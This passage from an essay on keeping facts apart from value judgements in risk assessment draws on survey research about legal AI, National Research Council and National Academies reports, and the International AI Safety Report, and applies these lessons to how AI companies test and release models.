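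Preferences can also depend on how researchers ask about them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that many people would choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but put a higher price on the second bet. In such cases, people may have no settled preference and instead form one while answering. Surveys about payment have the further problem that rich people can offer more. Respondents can also accept a 1% risk on a questionnaire without having to live with it.

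Researchers can also ask people to explain their judgments. Germans surveyed by Brauner and colleagues rated AI that administers justice as very risky, but the researchers didn't ask them why. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues asked 488 Germans in June 2025 to explain their views on legal AI. Participants read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each get legal advice from an AI. When the two can't agree, they go to court, where another AI mediates without a human judge. Participants described the risks and benefits of each use in their own words, rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and gave their reasons.

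The average ratings were almost identical, 3.29 out of 5 for advice and 3.28 for mediation, but people's concerns differed. Errors were the most common worry about both. For mediation, the second most common was the lack of a human element, such as empathy, while for advice it was whether the AI had the right legal knowledge. Ratings alone would not have shown this difference. The researchers also counted 17 kinds of risk from AI advice and eight kinds of benefit, yet the average rating leaned slightly towards the benefits, so a longer list of risks doesn't mean that people give the risks more weight.

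Many of the reasons were partly factual. One participant thought an AI could take more into account than a judge and might therefore be fairer, a claim researchers could test. Another combined a forecast that AI would overlook what was special about a case with a value judgement that "cost and time savings do not outweigh this disadvantage". People who believed AI was fair were more likely to accept both uses, but whether they thought German courts were fair made no significant difference. Together, the traits that Kieslich and colleagues measured, including age, politics and use of AI, explained only about 11% of the variation in ratings.

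The study shows what people consider but gives much less information about how heavily they weigh it. "The benefits outweigh the risks" combines probability and value, and "AI lacks empathy" could mean that its decisions will be worse or that a person is entitled to a human judge. A follow-up question could separate these by asking whether participants would accept an AI mediator if trials had shown that people on both sides found its settlements fairer than a judge's. Someone who still said no would be relying on a value. The story was also about a rent dispute, and several participants said they would be more cautious about a harder case.

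### Separating assessment from decision

Governments have tried to keep facts and values apart by dividing the work. In the early 1980s, after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and other substances, the US Congress asked for a study of whether a separate body should assess health risks for regulatory agencies. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to estimate how a hazard affects people's health. Risk management weighs the possible responses in light of economic, social and political concerns, and picks one.

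The committee recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management but advised against separate organisations. It thought assessors and managers needed to talk to each other, and that separating them would not give assessors better data. It also accepted that assessors make policy choices whenever data are lacking, for example when they choose a mathematical model to estimate the effects of a low dose from those of a high one. Douglas and Rudner would have agreed, since they thought full separation was impossible.

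The committee proposed making those choices in advance, in written guidelines that every agency would follow unless the scientific evidence justified an exception. According to a later National Academies account, this means the choices aren't left to individual assessors, or to managers who may already want to regulate a substance or leave it alone. An AI company could similarly decide how to treat an ambiguous result before it tests a model. Such guidelines still contain value judgements, but outsiders can criticise those judgements before anyone knows whom they will favour.

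A consistent method can still answer the wrong question. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) addresses this problem, arguing that people affected by a decision should help frame the assessment from the start. It describes a case in Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor industrial city that already had two oil refineries and a waste incinerator. When a company proposed a plant for cleaning contaminated soil, state officials planned to estimate how much extra risk the plant would create. Residents objected that they already bore more than their share of pollution. Federal officials then agreed to study the total pollution in the city, including how the hazards interact. Both studies could be scientifically sound, but only the second addresses whether adding another plant is fair.

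Tests of AI models involve the same kind of choice. A test of how much danger each new model adds to that from existing models may give a small number every time, even if the total danger grows quickly. A test of whether a model is safe to release does not address whether anyone should have built it. An expert can build a value judgement into such a question without noticing, and answering the question carefully will not reveal that judgement.

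The National Academies committee gave three reasons for involving the public: people have a right to a say, they know things that experts don't, and they may trust the result more. It also insisted that analysis alone isn't enough to make the decision. For instance, no analysis can show whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is the same, so the answer depends on how much one values spreading risk equally.

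There is little evidence that this approach works. The committee admitted that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples and that there was no clear definition of success. It also accepted that worries about cost and practicality were legitimate. Those worries are greater for AI, because Chester had about 40,000 residents, whereas a decision to build superintelligence would affect everyone on Earth, and someone would still have to choose who speaks for them.

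### Does the International AI Safety Report keep to the evidence?

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the most prominent assessment of AI risks that makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

It mostly keeps to this. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work (the false alarms of the earlier decision rule), while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm (the misses). They don't say which would be worse, so they leave the main value judgement to governments.

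Values still affected what Bengio and colleagues covered. The first edition, in 2025, discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They explain that uncertainty is greatest there and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, consider the broader concerns. This division is sensible, but a minister who reads only their report could conclude that a biased hiring system matters less than an AI that escapes human control. The report also says far more about risks than about benefits, so readers could not use it to work out a ratio of loss to benefit.

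Evidence and advice are also harder to separate than the promise of no recommendations suggests. Bengio and colleagues write that for AI to realise its full potential, "risks must be effectively managed". Read strictly, this is a causal claim about what the full benefits require. Most readers will take it as advice, because they assume that everyone wants those benefits. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw goes further and calls fair access to data and computing power essential.

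Some readers found recommendations in the report by Bengio and colleagues. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a news article from a sustainable development institute, says the report "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure and tools to detect AI-generated content. The report only lists these as measures that help a society absorb shocks and recover from them. The misreading is understandable, since experts who list five remedies seem to be recommending them. Bengio and colleagues could make it less likely by adding what each measure would cost and who might reasonably reject it.

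### People who prefer to keep their values hidden

All these methods need people to cooperate, and some people have reasons not to. A company that calls its model "safe" makes a choice about acceptable risk sound like a test result. A campaigner who says that science demands a ban also presents a value judgement as a scientific finding. A minister who claims only to follow the experts can blame them if things go wrong.

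The law can make it easier to see the values behind a verdict on AI. Kieslich and colleagues point out that the European Union leaves most assessments of AI risk to the companies themselves. A company may then estimate a risk, decide whether it is acceptable and profit from that decision. If companies published the estimate separately from the decision, outsiders could at least accept one and dispute the other.

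The timing of a risk analysis matters too. In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials put off the final risk analysis of a hazardous waste incinerator until its owners had built it and could run test burns. According to the National Academies committee, some residents feared that by then the owners would have spent so much that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the tests found. Developing a leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies run many of their safety tests after training the model. Bostrom's plan to build superintelligence quickly and then pause before launching it has the same problem on a much larger scale.

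Outsiders can ask a company, before it starts training, what test result would stop the release, and ask someone campaigning for a ban what evidence of safety would be enough to lift it. Either may have a good reason for not giving an exact figure. But if a company can't describe any result that would have stopped the release, then the decision didn't depend on its tests, and the company still owes the public an explanation of the values it did depend on.
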